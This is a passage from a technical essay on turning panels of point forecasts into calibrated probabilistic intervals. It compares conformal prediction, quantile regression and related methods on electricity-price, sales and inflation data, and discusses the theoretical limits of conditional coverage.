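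| Method | Theta, fitted | Theta, genuine | Exp. smoothing, fitted | Exp. smoothing, genuine | ARIMA, fitted | ARIMA, genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error quantiles | 3.10 | 2.58 | 3.25 | 1.76 | 3.52 | 3.15 |
| Conformal, absolute errors | 2.56 | 2.33 | 3.14 | 1.79 | 3.67 | 3.37 |
| Quantile regression | 4.59 | 3.48 | 0.52 | 2.30 | 4.53 | 3.91 |
| GARCH | 2.08 | 1.15 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 2.67 | 1.78 |

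Every combination improved on the model's own distribution, by up to 4.6 per cent. Fitted errors gave the better result in 11 of the 12 comparisons, which is surprising because fitted errors are usually too small. But Zaborowski and colleagues take only the shape of the distribution from the fitted errors. They then multiply each quantile's distance from the median by

s(h) / s(fit),

where s(fit) is the standard deviation of the fitted errors and s(h) is the one that the model's formula gives for h months ahead. Suppose the fitted errors have a standard deviation of 3 and their 90 per cent quantile is 4 above the median. If the formula gives 6 for twelve months ahead, the final quantile is 8 above the median.

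A user without access to the model has neither the fitted errors nor s(h) and so cannot apply the better version. The comparison also does not show that genuine errors are worse in general. The version with genuine errors was based on 72 fewer months of data, which Zaborowski and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the difference. It also used only one-month-ahead errors and scaled them to longer horizons with the model's formula. A user with an archive of twelve-month-ahead forecasts has the actual twelve-month errors, but the study did not test these. This omission matters most at longer horizons, where the advantage of fitted errors was generally larger.

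The columns for genuine errors are therefore the relevant ones here, though strictly only one month ahead, where no stretching is needed. In these columns, quantile regression did best for all three models. With a single forecast as input, it is the same as QRM, which also beat error quantiles and conformal prediction on German electricity prices.

Reconstructing genuine errors takes a lot of computing time. For one ARIMA series, the repeated fitting took 3.3 minutes, against 1.1 seconds for a single fit. Refitting all 14,407 series this way would take about a month on one thread. A user who has stored the forecasts does not need to refit the models, and the post-processing takes a tenth of a second per series for quantile regression and far less for the other methods.

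### A real panel of forecasters

Outside energy, *Predicting Inflation* (Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir, 2010) compared several post-processing methods on the American Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose members forecast consumer price inflation for the current quarter and the next four. Members' records have gaps, so the methods use only the panel's median and variance. The study fitted each method to the previous 40 quarters and tested it from the third quarter of 1995 to the first quarter of 2010.

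The table gives the CRPS, this time with the factor of two. The method in the first row treats each member's forecast as an equally likely outcome. The regression in the third row resembles ensemble model output statistics but allows different spreads above and below the centre. The mixture combines a normal distribution around the panel median with one around the median of the last 20 inflation rates. The method in the last row uses only those 20 rates and treats them as equally likely.

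| Method | Current quarter | 1 quarter later | 2 quarters later | 3 quarters later | 4 quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' forecasts as issued | 0.69 | 1.16 | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| Panel median, normal errors | 0.70 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| Regression using disagreement | 0.69 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| Mixture with recent inflation | 0.68 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
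| Recent inflation only | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Beyond the current quarter, post-processing reduced the panel's CRPS by 5 to 13 per cent. The choice of method made little difference, and setting the width from the forecasters' disagreement worked no better than setting it from past errors. The distribution that ignored the forecasters did about as well. At these horizons the panel's median was no more accurate than the median of recent inflation, and post-processing can correct a forecast's width but cannot add skill. In the current quarter the forecasters were much better informed, and post-processing barely improved their forecasts.

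With 59 quarters, only large differences can be distinguished from chance. Using normal errors around the panel median lowered the CRPS four quarters ahead from 1.27 to 1.13, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The last quarter of 2008, when prices fell at an annual rate of 9.2 per cent, had a large effect on all the scores.

Complicated models suffer most from such short records, as the flexible method did in Krüger and Plett's German data. Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir also fitted a regression with nine coefficients that used the spread of the panel and of recent inflation. For the first quarter of 2008, five of the nine estimates were exactly zero, and the resulting distribution had a standard deviation of 0.6 below its peak and 3.3 above it. Over the whole test, this regression scored within 0.02 of the simple normal method. Krüger and Nolte (2015), in *Disagreement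 versus Uncertainty*, likewise found that the spread of survey forecasts can help predict distributions of American economic variables, but only in models with few parameters.

### What changes the rankings

**Similarity of the forecasters.** Plain QRA, with its unstable weights, did badly on the 25 similar networks, where its 98 per cent interval score was 39 per cent higher than iQRA's. The networks all had the same design, so the gap between the highest and lowest forecast reflected only how unstable the training was that day. Forecasts from rival suppliers would also differ because of their data and opinions, and less similar forecasts would make QRA's weights easier to estimate. iQRA's lead over QRA and QRM may therefore be smaller or larger in a real panel.

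*A probabilistic forecast methodology for volatile electricity prices* (Cornell, Dinh and Pourmousavi, 2023) provides some evidence on more varied pools, with data on South Australian electricity prices for 2018 to 2021. It used quantile regression to combine models of different types, and the combination was more accurate than any of its members. But only one of the models produced point forecasts and the others produced quantiles, so someone who has only point forecasts cannot copy the method.

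Adding different kinds of forecasters to a pool can make it worse if they are less accurate. In *The cost of ensembling*, Zanotti (2025) averaged the quantile forecasts of the two to five most accurate of up to ten retail sales models. On weekly sales of about 15,000 products, the scaled pinball loss rose from 0.83 with two models to 1.01 with five, because the added models were much worse but had the same weight as the best. The best single model had a loss of 0.81. On daily Walmart sales, where the models were closer in quality, the loss stayed between 0.24 and 0.25 with two to five models.

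**Length of the calibration window.** A long window can include errors from market conditions that no longer hold. The two German studies overlap in 2023, when prices had fallen from their crisis levels. In that year, conformal prediction's CRPS was 13 per cent higher than isotonic regression's with a 364-day window, but only 6 per cent higher with the average over windows of 28 to 182 days. The two studies used different point forecasts, so the window may not be the only reason for the difference.

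The earlier study ran a cleaner test using a simple forecast that repeats the price from the day or week before, with normally distributed errors around it. Averaging over the four windows instead of using only the 182-day one reduced the CRPS by 5 per cent in Germany in 2023 and by 1 to 2 per cent in the other periods. For quarterly inflation, where 40 quarters is a long history, Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir found that window length made little difference.

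The simple methods are only slightly less accurate in calm periods. In the study of 25 networks, the CRPS of the error quantiles was 1 per cent above iQRA's in 2020, a difference that was not statistically significant, and 12 per cent above it in 2023. In early 2023 the window still held the large errors of 2022, and the error quantiles applied them to every forecast. Isotonic regression relies mainly on days with similar forecasts, so the crisis affected its distributions for low forecasts less, which probably explains why it had the lowest CRPS of all seven methods in 2023. It did worse in 2021, when German prices rose to new highs that its distributions could not reach.

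Isotonic regression can be weak in the tails, where it has to divide the few outcomes among different forecast levels. Lipiecki and colleagues scored the 20 outermost percentiles separately. On these percentiles, isotonic regression was the worst of the four single post-processing methods in both countries in 2021 and 2022, but the best in both in 2023. Its score in Germany in 2021 was 20 per cent worse than QRM's. In the study of 25 networks, its 80 per cent intervals scored better than those of conformal prediction, but its 98 per cent intervals scored 19 per cent worse.

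In the German data for 2019 and 2020, the four single post-processing methods and their average had a CRPS between 1.31 and 1.42, a range of about 8 per cent. An earlier study reported a CRPS of 1.66 for QRM on the same period, using a less accurate version of the same forecasting model. Better point forecasts therefore reduced QRM's CRPS by 19 per cent, more than switching between these methods could have.

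Changes in the data can affect the score as much as the choice of method. Lipiecki and colleagues ran the neural network with the earlier study's code and settings, but its CRPS rose from 1.304 to 1.342. They traced most of this 3 per cent increase to the archived wind and solar forecasts for 2015 to 2017, which no longer matched those the earlier study had used. Differences of one or two per cent between post-processing methods are smaller than this increase.

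## What the forecasters' outputs alone cannot tell

Every method so far uses only the forecasts, the disagreement among them and their past errors. If two occasions look the same in all of these, any method limited to them must treat the occasions alike, even if one outcome is far less certain than the other. A further assumption or extra information can sometimes overcome this limit.

### Coverage for every set of forecasts

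Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage for any distribution of outcomes. A user would prefer the same guarantee for conditional coverage, so that a 90 per cent interval contained the outcome nine times in ten for each particular set of forecasts. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that no useful method can give it. For a panel of four, the argument runs as follows:

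1. Suppose a method promises 90 per cent coverage for every set of forecasts and any distribution of outcomes. The record holds 364 occasions, and today's forecasts are 48, 50, 52 and 54.
2. Take a range around these four numbers so narrow that only one occasion in 100,000 falls inside it. The chance that the record contains such an occasion is 0.4 per cent.
3. Imagine a second world that differs only inside this range, where the outcome is equally likely to be anything between minus a billion and plus a billion.
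4. The record almost certainly looks the same in both worlds, so the method issues the same interval. An interval of ordinary length would nearly always miss in the second world and break the promise.
5. The method must therefore issue an enormous interval about nine times in ten, in the first world too. The billion could have been any number, so no finite length is enough.

The second world is absurd, but a guarantee for every distribution has to cover it. Lei and Wasserman (2012) proved a similar result in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, and *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* restates both results in terms of infinite expected length. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) show in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* that if the outcome has a limited range, the average length must be at least 90 per cent of that range, or 90 points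 for a vote share between 0 and 100 per cent. Without looking at the forecasts, a user could do equally well by issuing the whole range nine times in ten and an empty interval the tenth time.

The proof applies only to forecasts that practically never repeat. Vovk notes that if the same forecasts come up often, the user can calibrate on those occasions alone. Individual survey forecasts rounded to a tenth of a point do repeat, but four forecasters who each choose among ten values can produce 10,000 combinations.

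Seeing the forecasters' inputs would not help here, because longer lists of inputs repeat even less often. An assumption about the outcomes does help. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the textbook regression interval has exactly the right coverage for every input if the outcome is normal, with constant variance and a mean that is linear in the inputs. The user can apply it with the forecasts as inputs. Lei and Wasserman assume only that the outcome's distribution is smooth enough, but then conditional coverage becomes right only as the record grows without limit.

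### Coverage within groups

A more modest target is the stated coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of all occasions. For a stated level of 95 per cent, a 99.5 per cent interval achieves this, because even if all its misses fell in one such group, the group's miss rate would be at most 0.5/10, or 5 per cent. This solution is crude, but *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* proves that no method does essentially better. With normal errors, the 99.5 per cent interval is 43 per cent wider than an ordinary 95 per cent interval, and conformal prediction needs at least 199 past errors to keep it bounded.

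The user can still guarantee coverage within groups chosen in advance. For instance, the user could sort occasions by whether disagreement is above a fixed value and run conformal prediction separately in each group. Vovk proves that the guarantee then holds within each group, and advises against groups with fewer than about 100 cases. In a spam-detection test, prediction sets had a target error rate of 5 per cent. With one common calibration, they were wrong for 3.6 per cent of legitimate messages and 9.1 per cent of spam. Calibrating separately for each class brought both rates to about 5.1 per cent.

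*Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026) shows that separate calibration also preserves coverage under any change in the proportions of the groups, as long as the distribution of errors within each group stays the same. For example, the intervals would still be valid if high-disagreement days became twice as common.

Groups may also overlap, such as winter days and days with high forecasts. For this case, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, regress the scores on group membership with the pinball loss, including the new occasion in the fit. With G groups, coverage within a group that has a share p of all occasions lies between 1 − α and

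1 − α + G / ((n + 1) × p).

With 364 past occasions and four groups, each with a quarter of the occasions, a 90 per cent interval covers between 90 and 94.4 per cent in each group. With ten groups, each with a tenth of the occasions, the upper limit exceeds 100 per cent, so the guarantee no longer rules out intervals that are far too wide. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that this method's prediction sets were much larger than optimal in practice, partly because of the stronger guarantee. But in the simulations of *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026), the method achieved accurate coverage in overlapping groups and did better there than ordinary split conformal prediction.

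A user who can't name the groups can aim for coverage among occasions with similar forecasts. This is possible if the record is long compared with the number of forecasters. With more than twice as many forecasters as past occasions, guaranteeing coverage for every such set of occasions again requires intervals as wide as the crude solution's.

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*, keep the root mean square of the miss rates, taken over neighbourhoods of the inputs, below the stated level for any distribution. The earlier interval covers 97.5 per cent of outcomes on calm days and 60 per cent on turbulent ones, with one day in five turbulent. Its average miss rate is 10 per cent, but its root mean square miss rate is 18 per cent, because squaring gives the bad days more weight. Where ordinary conformal intervals already had good conditional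 coverage, Lee and Ren's intervals were about as wide.

### Regimes that the forecasts do not reveal

All these targets assume that the user can see which group an occasion belongs to. Suppose instead that nine days in ten are calm, with normal errors of standard deviation 1, and one in ten is a storm day, with standard deviation 10. Storms arrive at random and can't be predicted from the forecasts or their disagreement. The 90 per cent interval is then the forecast plus or minus 2.3 every day. It covers 98 per cent of outcomes on calm days and 18 per cent on storm days.

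Each morning there is a one in ten chance of a storm. Given that uncertainty, the interval contains the outcome with probability 0.9, so it is correct for what the user knows. It covers less than 90 per cent of outcomes on storm days, but only someone who later learns which days were stormy can see this. To cover 90 per cent on those days, the interval would have to be plus or minus 16.4 every day, ten times the width needed on calm days.

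Lee and Ren describe a method by Zhang and Candès (2024) that assumes the scores come from a mixture of distributions and obtains approximate conditional coverage. The assumption holds in this example but doesn't help, because the user sees nothing that indicates which distribution applies today. If storms lasted several days, the adaptive methods would widen the interval after the first miss.

Even unreliable information about the regime lifts the limit. The middle row of the table shows the case where a storm warning comes before 80 per cent of storm days and 10 per cent of calm days.

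| What the user knows | 90% interval around the forecast | Coverage, calm | Coverage, storm | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts and errors | ±2.3 | 98% | 18% | 16.5 |
| An imperfect warning | ±1.7 without a warning, ±12.5 with one | 93% | 66% | 11.8 |
| The regime | ±1.6 if calm, ±16.4 if stormy | 90% | 90% | 7.8 |

More than half of the warnings are false, but they improve the score by more than a quarter. The first row has the narrowest intervals on average and the worst score.

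Forecasters may know that an unusually unpredictable period is coming, but they can only express this by stating intervals, not by giving a single number. In Krüger and Plett's study, the intervals stated by members of the American survey widened during the pandemic but were generally too wide. A user could correct this by dividing each past error by the stated width and calibrating the ratios.

### An outside measure of uncertainty

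Economists have tested several public indicators as warnings. Glocker and Kaniovski (2025), in *Enhancing Macroeconomic Forecasts with Uncertainty-Informed Intervals*, use growth forecasts from the Austrian Institute of Economic Research, known as WIFO. The institute forecasts Austrian growth for the current and next year every March, June, September and December. Since 1996 it has also asked firms how easily they can predict their own business situation. The method needs only past errors and the indicator, so a user can apply it to a combined forecast:

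1. For each past forecast, record the squared error and the value of the indicator, ζ, when the forecast came out.
2. Regress the squared errors on the indicator. The fitted variance is v = σ² + β × (ζ − ζ̄), where ζ̄ is the indicator's average and σ² is estimated separately for each horizon and forecasting month.
3. Issue the new forecast plus or minus κ × √v, where κ sets the level (1.64 for 90 per cent with normal errors).

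With data for 1996 to 2019, β was 0.048 and clearly different from zero. Glocker and Kaniovski illustrate the effect with September forecasts, but its size depends on whether β is the same for all forecasts, and their tests reject a common value. The table gives √v in percentage points, calculated from their estimates, when the indicator is at its lower quartile (39.4), average (44.3) and upper quartile (48.2).

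| September forecast | Low uncertainty | Average | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current year, common β | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Current year, separate β | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Next year, common β | 1.29 | 1.38 | 1.44 |
| Next year, separate β | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.52 |

With a common β, the indicator seems to matter most for the current year. With separate βs, it hardly changes the current year's interval and has a moderate effect on the next year's. The common version also gives a negative variance for the current year at the indicator's lowest recorded value, 24.8. Modeling the logarithm of the squared error avoids this, but the indicator then has a much smaller effect on the interval's width. In a third version, which lets the variance depend on its own past, most estimates were not significant.

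In a regression that added four indicators to the firms' answers, the VIX (expected volatility in American shares) and an index of German policy uncertainty had significant positive effects. The coefficient on the VSTOXX, the European counterpart of the VIX, was negative but not significant, perhaps because the two move together and the regression can't separate their effects. Households' fear of unemployment added nothing.

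Glocker and Kaniovski then looked at the forecasts made in March 2022 and March 2023, each for two years. All four outcomes fell outside intervals based on past errors, while intervals based on the three significant indicators contained three of the four. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because any wider intervals would have contained more outcomes and the four forecasts concern only three different years. Glocker and Kaniovski also left the pandemic out of the estimation because its errors were so large. The regression uses 192 squared errors, but these come from only 24 years, and the unexplained parts of neighbouring forecasts' squared errors often had correlations above 0.9. The study shows that errors tend to be larger when firms are uncertain, but it doesn't test whether intervals that widen and narrow with the indicators score better over many years.

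### What each forecaster knew

A forecast of 3.5 per cent doesn't include the reasons behind it. Satopää, in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, gives the example of two doctors. One has seen only a patient's scan and the other only a blood test, and each puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 90 per cent. Someone who had seen both results would be more confident, but averaging the two forecasts still gives 90 per cent.

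Satopää calls a combined forecast efficient if it uses all the information in the individual forecasts. If each forecaster uses their own information accurately, a weighted average with fixed positive weights is never efficient when the forecasts differ. If each forecaster also has a finite amount of information, the same is true of the median, the trimmed mean and any other rule that stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts whenever they disagree. This is because accurate forecasts move further from the usual value when forecasters know more. A forecast that combines everyone's knowledge should therefore vary at least as much as any single forecast, but averaging makes it vary less.

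For example, suppose growth averages 2 per cent and departs from that average by the sum of four independent parts, each with variance 1. Both forecasters know the first part, only forecaster 1 knows the second, only forecaster 2 knows the third, and nobody can foresee the fourth. Satopää's formula gives the best linear combination as 2 plus two-thirds of each forecast's departure from 2. If both forecast 3.5, the combination is 2 + ⅔ × 1.5 + ⅔ × 1.5 = 4, which is higher than either forecast.

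| Centre of the interval | Error variance | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One forecaster | 2 | ±2.3 |
| Mean of the two | 1.5 | ±2.0 |
| Best linear combination | 1.33 | ±1.9 |
| Everything the two know between them | 1 | ±1.6 |

An interval built from the mean forecast's past errors has correct marginal coverage, but it is slightly too wide and often off centre. When the mean forecast is 3.5, the outcome is above the interval 9.5 per cent of the time and below it 1.5 per cent of the time, and these rates swap when the mean forecast is 0.5.

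Past outcomes can correct this part of the problem. In a long record, a regression of the outcome on the mean forecast would give a slope of 4/3, as would any quantile regression that doesn't force the weights to add up to one. Winkler's formula can't make this correction because it includes no usual value to move the forecast away from.

Real forecasters also make random mistakes, which call for the opposite correction. If each forecast in the example contained an independent mistake with variance 1, the best slope would be 1 and the plain mean would need no adjustment. With many forecasters, these mistakes average out, and Satopää shows that averages are then inefficient again under mild conditions. The user should therefore estimate the slope from the record rather than assume one.

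The gap between the last two rows of the table remains no matter how long the record is. Suppose both forecasters predict 3.5. They may share the same news, worth 1.5 points, and the best forecast is then 3.5. If they instead each have separate news worth 1.5 points, the best forecast is 5. Only knowledge of the forecasters' inputs can distinguish these cases.

Averaging loses more accuracy the more the forecasters' information differs. At a country fair in 1906, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox they could all see. Their average was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The Good Judgment Project, by contrast, collected probabilities for political and economic events on which people had very different information. Moving the average probability away from 50 per cent considerably reduced its squared error.

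### Errors larger than any on record

Past errors also provide little information about events too rare to be expected among them. For any threshold above the forecast plus the largest of n past errors, the conformal limits that Allen and colleagues use allow the probability of a higher outcome to be anything from 0 to 1/(n+1). In Example B, with 19 past errors and a forecast of 50, the chance of an outcome above 59 could be 5 per cent or one in a million. A user needs 999 past errors to set a finite upper limit that the outcome should exceed only once in a thousand occasions. That is less than three years of daily forecasts but about 250 years of quarterly ones.

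Going further requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. For Example B, the table compares a normal distribution with a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails. Both have the same mean and standard deviation as the 19 past errors.

| Upper limit for the outcome | Normal | Student's t |
|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 57.2 | 56.7 |
| 99.9% | 61.3 | 71.5 |

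The two distributions give nearly the same value for a limit that can be checked against the record, but their values differ by ten units for one that can't. The 19 errors are too few to show which shape is right. The largest, 9, is plausible under both, since 23 per cent of such records would contain an error at least that far from the mean under the normal distribution and 36 per cent under the other. A user with records of similar quantities could pool them to estimate the shape, but would then have to assume that the quantities have similar tails.

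### Shocks and strategic forecasts

A shock without precedent involves both a hidden regime and a short record. If one quarter in a hundred is a storm, a record of 40 quarters has a 67 per cent chance of containing none. The 90 per cent interval from such a record is about plus or minus 1.6, and it covers 13 per cent of outcomes in a storm. The exchangeability guarantee doesn't protect the user, because it averages over all the records that might have occurred, including those with storms. Adaptive methods respond only after the first miss. Before then, warning can come only from people's judgement of events that have not happened yet and from indicators such as WIFO's.

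Forecasters may also have reasons not to report what they believe. Satopää notes that they may conceal some of their information, and that a combination can use only the information reflected in the forecasts. Zarnowitz and Lambros suspected that forecasters herd, moving their numbers towards one another's.

When forecasters don't report what they believe, the effect on the interval depends on how their reports differ from their beliefs. Suppose the four forecasters who believe 48, 50, 52 and 54 each move halfway towards the panel mean and report 49.5, 50.5, 51.5 and 52.5. The mean is still 51, so the interval from its past errors is unaffected, but the variance of the forecasts falls to a quarter of its original value and an interval scaled from disagreement becomes half as wide. If three of them instead copy the first, disagreement vanishes and the error variance of the mean in Example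 A rises from 10 to 16. Forecasters who exaggerate their differences to attract attention would make the spread too large.

If forecasters' reporting habits stay constant, the record of past errors already includes their effect, so intervals based on those errors or on a regression on disagreement allow for them. The intervals become unreliable when the habits change, for example when forecasters herd only in a crisis or a supplier's contract starts to penalise errors in one direction. Forecast dates can help expose copying. Asking forecasters for intervals and paying them by a proper scoring rule gives them a reason to report what they believe, but only if the payment matters more to them than their reputation.
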